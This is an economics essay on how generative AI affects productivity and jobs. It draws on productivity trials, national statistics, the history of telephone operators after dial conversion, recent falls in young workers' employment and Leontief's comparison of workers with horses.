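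Other workers have lost time with AI without noticing. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they already knew well. It randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 per cent.

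METR began a second trial later in 2025. Programmers who had also taken part in the first now seemed to finish tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, and new recruits about 4 per cent faster, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero gain. Many programmers refused to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. METR thought the true gain was likely to be larger than the one it measured.

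The first trial gives reason to doubt surveys in which workers report their own time savings. Fortune (2026) cites a London School of Economics study in which employees using AI could save up to a working day a week. Even if that is right, a saved day raises a firm's output only if the employee fills it with other work, and the accountant who left his finished spreadsheet on the desk for two days did not.

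*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled studies of programmers published from 2022 to 2025. It found an average gain of 0.33 standard deviations, which puts the typical AI user ahead of about 63 per cent of non-users. The pooled gain changed little as newer studies were added, although the models had improved a great deal. The paper infers that better models may not be the main source of gains. But each pooled estimate averages the new studies with all the earlier ones, so a recent improvement would raise it only slightly. If ten studies found a gain of 0.3 and two later ones found 0.6, the average would be 0.35. Since 2025 programmers have also moved to AI agents, which most of these studies did not test.

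### National figures

American productivity has grown faster lately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports growth of 2.4 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Since the end of 2019 the average has been 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. In the third quarter output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest since 2020. But the bureau's first estimate was 3.6 per cent, and a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. Workers received 52.7 per cent of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

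Nearly half of the period since 2019 had passed before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is unlikely to explain all of the recent pickup in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes. Tighter immigration rules, for example, have removed workers from farming and construction, where output per hour is relatively low, and this raises the average even if no one becomes more productive.

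Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, looked for AI's effect by comparing industries. Industries that used more AI grew faster, but this explained little of the national improvement. A chart in the Kansas City Fed bulletin ranks industries by their contribution to that improvement. The lower-ranked industries, which account for about 64 per cent of the economy's value added, together contributed nothing. In the 1920s, by contrast, nearly every branch of manufacturing improved.

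Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth vary about tenfold. The bank BMO reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, expected 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points a year in early 2026, while most private-sector economists expected 0.1 to 0.3. Over ten years, the economists' range would add 1 to 3 per cent to output per hour, and Anthropic's would add 10 to 13 per cent. Forecasters disagree mostly about the inputs to the calculation. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* shows that Daron Acemoglu and the team of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 but reached very different results because they assumed different inputs.

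People can expect a delay and still expect a lot from AI. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, believe that an explosion in AI's abilities is already under way, but they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, which would be roughly double the usual American rate.

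### Adopt now, or wait?

The history of the electric motor gives a firm that fears falling behind reasons both to adopt early and to wait. An owner who used motors to turn the old shafts in the 1890s often saved some fuel, but had to rebuild later to get the larger gains. An owner who kept a working steam plant until about 1920 could copy methods that others had paid to develop, since Henry Ford was deliberately open about how his assembly lines worked. Hauliers who kept horses for short rounds were in a similar position.

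For the firm with 100 workers, waiting can be as profitable as starting at once. If it starts at once, it loses $1 million in each of the first two years and gains $1 million in each of the next eight, so it is $6 million ahead after ten years. If it instead waits two years, copies what others have learned, and finishes its redesign in one year, it loses $1 million in year 3 and gains $7 million over the next seven years, which also leaves it $6 million ahead.

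Small changes in the assumptions break the tie. If a better version of the tool arrives in year 3 and the early firm has to spend another year on redesign, it ends up only $4 million ahead, so waiting would have been better. If the firm that waits cannot copy the methods and needs two years for its own redesign, it also gains only $4 million. The early firm does better still if it permanently wins customers from the other firm in the meantime.

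Starting early is most valuable when the lessons are specific to the firm and will still apply to the next version of the tool. Cleaning up a firm's records and learning which of its tasks AI gets wrong may qualify. Learning the quirks of one year's chatbot probably doesn't, because models improve quickly and later ones are often easier to use. Trying a cheap tool on a few tasks costs little in either case, but rebuilding the business around it is expensive, so the timing of that decision matters more.

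Waiting to copy rivals carries a risk not included in the calculations. Established firms are good at their present methods and may be unable to reorganise later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms more than five years old contribute little to productivity growth on balance, and write that technology often advances "one company death at a time". But the same evidence suggests that many established firms that try to reorganise will fail, even if they start early.

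Adopting AI is easier for a worker than for a firm, since learning to use a chatbot takes hours or days. Starting early matters more for a worker whose employer has set a deadline, or whose rivals are building knowledge that is hard to acquire later. The customer support study is mildly reassuring for workers who start late, because the AI assistant helped beginners most.

### Telling a delay from an absence of gain

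In the first two years of the J-curve example, a firm makes $9 million of goods with 100 workers whether its redesign will succeed or fail. So weak figures today don't prove that AI will disappoint, but they aren't evidence that large gains are coming either. Supporters of nuclear power could also have explained its disappointing early years as a delay, but it never became too cheap to meter.

Data on jobs are ambiguous in the same way. Esposito and Zhang found that, up to early 2026, payrolls had changed no differently in industries more exposed to language models than in less exposed ones. Their model predicts this result if AI is spreading gradually, but they acknowledge that the result would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

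Following individual firms over several years would better show whether the gains from AI are delayed or simply small. If they are delayed, they should grow with the time since a firm adopted AI, as they did with information technology. Firms that reorganised their work should also pull ahead of those that only bought subscriptions. If the gains are small, both groups should stay level with similar firms that did not adopt AI. Researchers would have to account for well-run firms, which may adopt early and would have grown faster anyway.

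Another open question is whether firms are making the hidden investment, since the J-curve explanation holds only if some of them are spending heavily on redesign and training now. A firm whose executives use AI for an hour and a half a week and have changed nothing else has no particular reason to expect the later rise in productivity.

Anyone who explains weak results as a delay should say how long the delay will last. If AI follows the pattern of earlier information technology, firms that began investing seriously in 2023 should see their largest benefits around 2030. The economist Nicholas Bloom, whom 高 quotes, notes that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet left almost no mark on the economy in their first five years, and that major technologies usually need more than ten. Many forecasters expect generative AI to break this pattern by late 2027, when it reaches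 the five-year mark. If it doesn't, that will be evidence against their forecasts but not yet against Bloom's view, which allows for a longer wait.

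## Who loses work: established workers and newcomers

The gains from AI may take years to arrive, and they may not go to the people who lose work in the meantime. Employment totals can hide these losses. If an insurance office dismisses ten clerks in their fifties while a software firm in the same town hires twelve graduates, the town's total employment rises by two.

Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that the American occupations where AI is most applicable grew in both employment and pay between 2019 and 2024. That result does not count people who failed to get a first job in those occupations, so it helps to separate **established workers**, who are already in an occupation when a tool arrives, from **newcomers**, who enter the labour market afterwards.

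### Telephone operators

Before telephones had dials, an operator at the local exchange connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The work grew faster than the number of customers, since a town's hundredth subscriber added 99 possible connections. In 1920 about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators, and AT&T, the dominant telephone company, was the country's largest employer. Turning a telephone's dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange, so a local call needed no operator.

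Feigenbaum and Gross (*Answering the Call of Automation*, 2024) used census records to study what happened to these women and to the young women who came after them. They focused on white, American-born women, who held about nine in ten operator jobs (AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940). The figures in the table are their percentages multiplied by their totals, in thousands.

| Operators in the telephone industry | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
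|---|---|---|---|
| All | 135 | 182 | 153 |
| White, American-born women aged 16–25 | 92 | 108 | 42 |
| White, American-born women over 25 | 30 | 60 | 92 |

There were more telephone operators in 1940 than in 1920, although by then 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones had dials. The network had grown, and operators still handled long-distance calls, emergencies and enquiries. This work required experience, so the number of young operators fell by more than half while the number of older ones tripled.

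Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women and concluded that older operators' jobs were not safe. This table alone might suggest otherwise because many of the older operators in it worked in cities that still had manual exchanges.

AT&T's regional companies converted to dial one exchange at a time. Preparation took two or three years, but the change took only a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross dated the changes from company records and some 26,000 newspaper pages, then focused on 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole city usually changed at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had changed. A city's size explained much more of the timing than the state of its job market, and some of the timing looks arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, waited until March 1939. This makes the cities that had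 not changed a reasonable guide to what would have happened in the others without dial telephones.

Following the women was harder, because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where descendants attach census records to their ancestors. They linked about 27,500 operators to the census ten years later and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods.

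Roughly one operator in four still had the job ten years later in cities that kept manual exchanges, compared with about one in six in cities that converted. Women over 25 suffered most. They were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working and more likely to have moved away. Former operators who did work were in occupations that paid about 5 per cent less than those of comparable operators elsewhere.

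These averages are fairly small, even though the machine eliminated most of the local jobs, because most operators would have left anyway. Turnover ran as high as 40 per cent a year, and many women left paid work as they got older. The harm fell on the minority who would have stayed in one of the few jobs that could become a career for a woman.

According to a 1933 Labor Department survey, 18 of 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities were working for the telephone company again a year after losing their jobs, and 33 had jobs in other industries, including shops, offices and factories. The other 27 were in neither group. Many of those who found work had been unemployed first and now earned less.

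### The young women who came afterwards

As soon as a city converted, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 dropped by 50 to 80 per cent, but the share of young women in work did not noticeably fall. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of working women who held each job.

| Job | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.49 | +0.55 |
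| Restaurant worker | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Women in their early twenties moved into offices and restaurants in similar numbers, and the typical pay of their occupations did not detectably fall. Most of the teenagers went to restaurants, and the typical pay of the teenagers' occupations fell by about 2 per cent.

The estimate for total employment is imprecise. Conversion eliminated operator jobs held by 0.66 per cent of all young women, working or not. The estimated change in the share of young women working was almost zero, with a standard error of 0.43 percentage points, so a fall of 0.66 points is unlikely but not firmly excluded. Wages did not clearly fall either, but the wage data are too limited to rule out a 10 per cent drop.

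Telephone companies usually raised their rates after installing dials, so cheaper calls did not create the replacement jobs. Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had never employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found uses for workers who had become easier to hire, which is one way the new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model could arise. But newcomers did well mostly where other employers were hiring. Young women's employment fell after conversion to dial in cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, and cities that depended on manufacturing also adjusted less well.

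### New job titles

Medical stenographer was one of the job titles that appeared in this period. David Autor and three co-authors measured new titles across the whole economy by comparing successive census lists. According to Esposito and Zhang, Autor's team estimated that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals the share was 74 per cent.

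Many new titles are specialised versions of old ones, so it doesn't follow that 60 per cent of workers do something nobody did in 1940. A medical stenographer, for example, took notes much as other stenographers did. The pace of new work is hard to measure. In Autor's data, the share of work in titles added over the previous decade tripled from 3.8 per cent in 1990 to 11.4 per cent in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, who compared each decade with a different catalogue, found that the share fell from 8.2 to 4.4 per cent.

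Esposito and Zhang also estimated that about a fifth of American work in 2018 was in job titles added since 1990. That was 1.09 times the share of employment lost by occupations that had not kept pace with total employment. New work therefore roughly offset lost work, but the comparison doesn't track individual workers. An accounting clerk who lost her job in 1995 would have gained nothing from a new job that went to a graduate in another city.

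### Old firms and new firms

New work often comes from new employers. Esposito and Zhang, who both work for the AI company micro1, compared American firms operating before 1978 with those that first hired in 1978 or later. Between 1978 and 1998, as computers spread, the older firms lost 5.7 million jobs and the newer ones added 43.1 million. By 1998 the newer firms had 42 per cent of all payroll jobs. Firms that started in a given year still had about 80 per cent of their original payroll five years later.

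The comparison partly guarantees this result, because the older group can lose firms but never gain any, and so would tend to shrink even without computers. The comparison between industries is more telling. Esposito and Zhang scored each industry by how many automation patents applied to its workers' occupations. By 1982, industries scoring one standard deviation above average had lost jobs at older firms equal to about 5 per cent of their 1978 employment, relative to the average industry. New firms had made up less than one point of that. By 1998 the shortfall at older firms had grown to about 9 points and the extra jobs at new firms to about 6, but both figures are so uncertain that the later recovery is only suggestive.

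Esposito and Zhang warn that job losses appear in official statistics before gains. If a firm dismisses a bookkeeper in March, she drops out of its payroll count that month. If she then starts a business and works alone for two years before hiring an assistant, the first new payroll job appears two years after the old one disappeared. In 2024 the number of American businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of those businesses are part-time, so they are not equivalent to payroll jobs.

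They simulated how this delay would affect figures for AI. In their model, AI's efficiency gains spread over seven years and paid hours fall by 0.23 per cent at the lowest point. If new work takes one to three years on average to reach the statistics, the measured fall is 0.6 to 1 per cent, and the recovery shows up in the data as much as five years late.

Payroll figures can miss job losses. A firm that decides not to hire a graduate reports no dismissal, and the graduate may be working elsewhere or still studying. Early evidence suggests that many job losses from AI are of this kind.

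### Workers aged 22 to 25

The most widely discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their August 2026 revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts the gap at 19 per cent.

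Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups according to how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

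The 16 and 19 per cent figures are not directly comparable, because the 16 per cent figure, from 2025, came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes affecting a whole firm. On the simpler measure, the gap widened from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent eleven months later.

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the decline among the young does not show in the total, as was the case with telephone operators.

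Firms adjusted mostly by hiring fewer young people, rather than by losing more of the ones they already employed, and base pay hardly changed. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues judged how each occupation uses AI from records of how people use Anthropic's Claude.

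The people in each age group change over time. Most workers aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 18 and 21 when ChatGPT appeared, and few had started a career. The study therefore compares one generation of newcomers with another, much as Feigenbaum and Gross did for young women after their cities converted.

### Other explanations

Interest rates may explain part of the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising them sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after the rate rise but before ChatGPT's release.

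Some firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic. Brookings points out that a chief executive would rather blame AI for a hiring freeze than admit to overhiring, so companies' own explanations are weak evidence. Remote work is a third possible cause. Beginners learn more slowly when they seldom meet their colleagues, so employers may have started to prefer experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates and suitability for remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022 young workers in exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline did more than undo a hiring boom. It is also hard to see why interest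 rates would hurt 23-year-olds in occupations where AI does the task but not in those where it assists.

Other results weaken the case that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when the researchers allow for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the difference between occupations began before generative AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, adds that the estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on the choice of method. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. The researchers describe their results as patterns and do not claim to have shown that AI caused them.

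Interest rates and over-hiring explain the start of the decline better than its continuation. SIEPR notes that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for other influences, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. By then AI was more capable and more firms were using it, so an effect from AI is more plausible than in 2022.

Unemployment figures do not clearly show who is losing work to AI. Since 2022 unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among American workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. Among recent graduates it reached 5.6 per cent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. Brookings calls the research inconclusive, partly because different measures of exposure identify different occupations as the most affected.

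### Britain and Denmark

SIEPR reports that researchers in Britain, like those in the United States, have found a negative effect on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI, beginning in 2022. AI models could do very little then, so other causes may have contributed in Britain too.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers whose use of AI they could link to official records. They found no change in earnings or hours two years after workers began using AI, and could rule out an effect larger than 2 per cent, according to Esposito and Zhang. This is strong evidence that AI had not yet harmed the people who used it at work. But people who were never hired have no earnings or hours to compare, so the result is compatible with a fall in hiring.

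### Customer service

Like telephone operators, many customer service representatives answer calls from the public. According to SIEPR, employment of young representatives in the ADP data has fallen notably since ChatGPT's launch, while employment of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown. The timing does not prove that AI caused the decline.

Among the telephone operators already in the job, by contrast, the older women suffered most.

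### Did the telephone exchange and AI hurt different people?

| | Telephone exchanges, 1920–1940 | AI in the United States, to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Established workers | Those over 25 more often out of work ten years later | No comparable gap for experienced workers |
| Newcomers in the affected occupations | 50 to 80 per cent fewer young operators | 19 per cent fewer than if they had kept pace |
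| Newcomers in any job | No clear change in the share working | Unsettled |

Part of the reason automating the telephone exchange seems to have hurt established workers, while AI seems to be hurting newcomers, is that researchers measured different things. Feigenbaum and Gross measured whether young women had any job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how many young people worked in exposed occupations compared with other occupations. By the second measure, dial telephones also hurt young women badly.

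The American gap could appear even if every young person found work. Suppose there are 100 young workers in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten who would have joined the first group join the second instead. The groups then number 90 and 110, a gap of 18 per cent with nobody unemployed. But total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by about 2 per cent while employment in every older group grew, and graduate unemployment has risen. Some of the missing young workers may have jobs at new firms, which the sample leaves out because it covers only firms that already existed in 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but ADP's clients may not be typical of new businesses.

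Part of the contrast is probably real. A telephone exchange lost most of its local work in a few minutes, so the company suddenly had too many operators. AI has so far taken over parts of jobs, and a firm can adjust by not replacing people who leave. Experience also counted for less when the machine took over the exact task an operator had spent years learning.

Time may explain some of the remaining difference. The operators' losses show up ten years after they were counted in the job, while the AI data cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release. If AI agents take over whole jobs, established workers could lose work too, and they would find it harder to start again, as operators over 25 did.

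### Where later experts would come from

Brynjolfsson and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and from working beside experienced colleagues. Employment has fallen among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge and grown among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. The researchers suggest that AI may be doing the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring a beginner.

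But beginners gained their tacit knowledge while doing those tasks. A trainee accountant who checks figures all day also learns which figures look wrong. If firms hire fewer trainees, there will be fewer experienced accountants later.

The shortage would take a long time to show. Suppose an occupation has 3,000 experts who each work for 30 years, so that 100 retire every year. Firms hire 100 juniors a year, who take five years to become experts. If firms then cut junior hiring by 19 per cent, to 81 a year, this happens:

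| Years after the cut | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 2,905 |
| 20 | 2,715 |
| 35 | 2,430 |

The number of experts stays the same for five years, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. After ten years the occupation has lost only 3 per cent of its experts. A firm that then wants more has to wait another five years for new recruits to qualify. No single firm has much reason to prevent this, since a rival can hire the juniors it has paid to train.

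The example assumes that the occupation will still need 3,000 experts. If each expert can do more with AI and demand does not grow, 2,430 may be enough. Training could also become faster. New customer support staff improved the most with an AI assistant, and a junior who learns in three years what used to take five would partly make up for smaller intakes. But the Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they no longer had it, so juniors who work faster with AI are not necessarily learning faster.

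Telephone companies could manage with fewer beginners because they eventually needed fewer operators, but hospitals came to need more radiologists. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists. If they had, fewer new radiologists would have qualified in the years when hospitals could not fill their vacancies.

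## Are workers in the position of the driver or of the horse?

When trucks replaced horse-drawn wagons, they put horses out of work but not drivers. People who expect AI to behave like earlier tools usually compare today's workers with the drivers. The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief thought workers might end up in the horses' position.

### Leontief's argument

Leontief made the comparison several times. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) he wrote that people would lose their place as the most important factor in production, just as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors. Timothy Taylor quotes two other versions at length on his blog, Conversable Economist. One is an essay in *Scientific American* from September 1982 and the other a newsletter article from April 1983. Together they amount to this:

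1. Machines used to replace human muscle. Computers are replacing the human nervous system, and they take on simple mental tasks first and harder ones later.
2. Cheaper goods will not create enough work, because people cannot eat or wear much more than they already do. They will buy more services, but machines are taking over service work as well.
3. Accepting less will not save displaced workers. A farmer could not put off buying a tractor by feeding his horses less.
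4. So the economy will produce more and need fewer people.
5. Markets reward most people for their work, so a market that needs less work will not share out the gains.

Much depends on the third premise. Economists usually expect the pay of displaced workers to fall until someone hires them, which leaves them poorer but employed. But a horse needs a certain amount of food whatever its work is worth. Suppose it costs $80 a year to keep and a tractor does the same work for $60. The farmer would keep the horse if it could live on $60, but a horse on three quarters of its ration cannot pull a plough. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) says that an extra horse was no longer worth its feed and care once American horse numbers had peaked, and asks what would happen to people without property if the same became true of them.

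Leontief (1979) also warned that the usual measure of labour productivity gives odd results when applied to horses. If a farm that grows 1,000 bushels a year with ten horses replaces nine of them with a tractor and grows the same amount, output per horse rises from 100 bushels to 1,000, even though the farm now needs only one horse. A rise in output per worker therefore does not prove that workers have become more valuable.

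So far Leontief has been wrong about unemployment. He wrote when the American rate was above 10 per cent, and he thought each business cycle was leaving it higher than the last. Taylor points out that the rate has since fallen to 5.5 per cent or less in several periods. Leontief's examples of shrinking service work were banking and secretarial work. The number of typists did fall, but the number of bank tellers fell only after 2007. Taylor thinks the evidence supports Leontief more on inequality, because incomes have become more unequal and opportunities for low-skilled workers have shrunk.

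### Why horses looked safe

A forecast that has failed for forty years can still come true, as the history of the horse shows. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, point out that the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railways replaced the stagecoach, yet the number of American horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900. Economists call the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to go round the "lump of labour fallacy". Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in 1900 dismissing worries about horses as a "lump of equine labor fallacy", though most of the horses were gone by 1960.

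The tractor replaced horses on farms, though at first it seemed likely to help them. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet, which promised that farms would always need some horses for light jobs. A farming magazine of the same year expected tractors to relieve horses of heavy work and keep them in better spirits. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses. In 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5 per cent had a tractor and no horses. But tractors kept improving and eventually took over the light jobs too.

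This history weakens the argument that people will keep their work because they always have. It does not show that they will lose it, since people differ from horses in ways that may matter.

### How people differ from horses

Unlike horses, people can own the machines that do their work. Leontief described a prosperous farm in Iowa where the family had once worked 75 or 80 hours a week. By 1982 machines did much of the work. The family's labour probably earned no more than before, but the family lived far better because it also earned income from its capital. Taylor replies that Leontief left out the neighbours, about 90 per cent of whom had left farming.

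Most workers own too little to live as that family did. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of the population has generally owned little more than 5 per cent of wealth in every known society. Suppose machines did so much of the work that 90 per cent of all income went to owners. A poorer half with 5 per cent of the wealth would get 4.5 per cent of total income from what it owned. Each person in that half would get, on average, 9 per cent of the average income for the whole population.

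A government could spread ownership more widely. Since 1976 Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884, or about 47 hours' pay for someone who earns $40 an hour. It would have to be about 44 times as large to replace a full-time wage at that rate.

People can also vote. Leontief observed that "horses don't vote", meaning that a farmer could get rid of them without causing a political problem. Voters can restrict a machine, raise the minimum wage or pay themselves a dividend, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can revolt. These powers mostly affect who gets the income and do not make labour more useful. Laws can preserve a job directly, as the rule on who may read a scan does for radiologists. But far more voters buy goods that travel by truck than drive trucks, so they may not vote to protect drivers'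 jobs.

Leontief's essay warned that the economy could suffer from the loss of displaced workers' purchasing power, but a single firm has little reason to keep workers for the sake of their spending. Suppose a firm pays 100 workers $5 million a year and a machine can do their work for $2 million. If the workers spend 1 per cent of their pay on the firm's products, dismissing them costs the firm $50,000 in sales and saves it $3 million.

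The related argument that there will always be work because people always want more holds only if people are needed to produce what is bought. Brynjolfsson and McAfee answer that demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century, but this has not kept horses in work.

Some services need a person because customers are paying for human involvement. Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider this the best reason to think that human labour will survive, and cite plays, sporting events, bars with regular customers, coaches and therapists. People would still watch the Olympic final even if a robot could run faster than any athlete.

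This protects some work, but it may not protect pay. Suppose 10 workers in every 100 provide personal services, and 40 of the others lose their jobs and join them. To keep all 50 on the old wage, customers would have to spend five times as much on these services, while many of them have lost their own pay. People also sometimes give up human contact for convenience, as bank customers did when they moved from the counter to the phone.

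Finally, new tasks have offset much of the displacement in the past. Taylor criticises Leontief for hardly discussing new industries. But a new task employs people only if they do it better or more cheaply than a machine. Trucks created the task of driving them, and people got that work because no machine could drive. AI can do many kinds of work, so it may be able to do some new tasks as soon as they appear.

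### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

Another reply to Leontief is that people can find work even if machines are better at everything. The reason is **comparative advantage**, the principle that a firm should give a job to the person or machine that gives up the least by doing it, even if another could do it better.

Suppose an AI system can write 10 reports or answer 20 letters in an hour, while a clerk can write one report or answer 10 letters. The AI is faster at both, but answering a letter takes it as long as writing half a report, while it takes the clerk only as long as writing a tenth of one. A firm with one such system should therefore have it write reports and have the clerk answer letters. Each hour the clerk spends on letters frees half an hour of the AI's time, enough for five more reports.

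The clerk's pay depends on what that half hour costs. If the firm can rent a second AI system for $80 an hour, it can get the clerk's ten letters answered for $40, so it will pay the clerk at most $40 an hour. If the rent falls to $8 an hour, the letters cost $4. The clerk still has a comparative advantage in letters, but the firm gains by employing the clerk only if the pay is below $4 an hour. The last column shows how long the clerk would have to work to pay $1,000 a month for a flat.

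| Rent of the AI system per hour | Most the clerk can earn per hour | Hours of work to pay $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $40 | 25 |
| $40 | $20 | 50 |
| $20 | $10 | 100 |
| $8 | $4 | 250 |

A full-time job is about 173 hours a month, so in the last row the clerk cannot pay for the flat. If the law sets a minimum wage of $10, the job disappears once the rent falls below $20. Comparative advantage means there is always something useful for the clerk to do, but it does not guarantee a wage the clerk can live on. This is Leontief's third premise in modern terms.

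The clerk could buy less of the things that AI does not make cheaper, which probably include land and housing, but just as many reports. A report that takes the AI six minutes costs $8 when the AI rents for $80 an hour and 80 cents when it rents for $8. An hour of the clerk's pay buys five reports in both cases.

The ceiling can stay high if AI systems are scarce, because the rent then depends on what the most eager user will pay, which could be far more than the cost of running a system. The rent falls towards that cost as firms build more systems. Prices have been falling even as quality improves. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than the version before it and up to 30 per cent faster. However, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) notes that many tasks already do not justify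 paying for the best model.

A worker may also notice nothing until the ceiling reaches the current wage. If the clerk earns $25, a fall in the AI's cost from $40 to $26 doesn't affect the clerk's pay, but a fall below $25 starts to pull it down. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes this point in his essay *Horses* (2025), where he notes that engines improved steadily for two centuries but became as good as a horse suddenly.

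### What the machine needed from people

In 1920, the price of a machine did not limit a truck driver's pay, because no machine could steer a truck. Spreadsheets and calculators also needed someone to direct them. Each of these machines did only one kind of task, so people who lost that task could spend more time on related ones. The human computers of the 1940s, whose only task was calculation, were closer to the position of the horse.

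Today's AI does many kinds of task. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar, researching online, drafting summaries, analysing scientific data, and building and testing a website. A clerk who loses data entry to a spreadsheet can move to writing to customers, but if the same AI system does both, the clerk has to move to work that is less like either task.

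AI also needs less direction than earlier tools. Spreadsheet users choose every formula, while someone using an AI agent can describe a result and let the system choose the steps. A person still has to decide what they want and judge whether the result is good. But one person can do that for several agents at once, so the need for someone in charge protects fewer jobs than it did when each truck needed a driver.

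| | Truck, spreadsheet or calculator | AI agent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | One | Most kinds of office work, with uneven quality |
| Who chooses the steps | The user | Often the agent |
| Mistakes | Mostly the user's own, or an obvious breakdown | Can look like good work |

### How much AI can do alone

METR, which ran the trials with programmers, measures the length of tasks AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's **time horizon** as the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and doubles about every 3.6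 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

The METR chart does not measure whether AI can replace knowledge workers, although Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of that workforce. Most of the tasks involve software, and a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length. Models do worse where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

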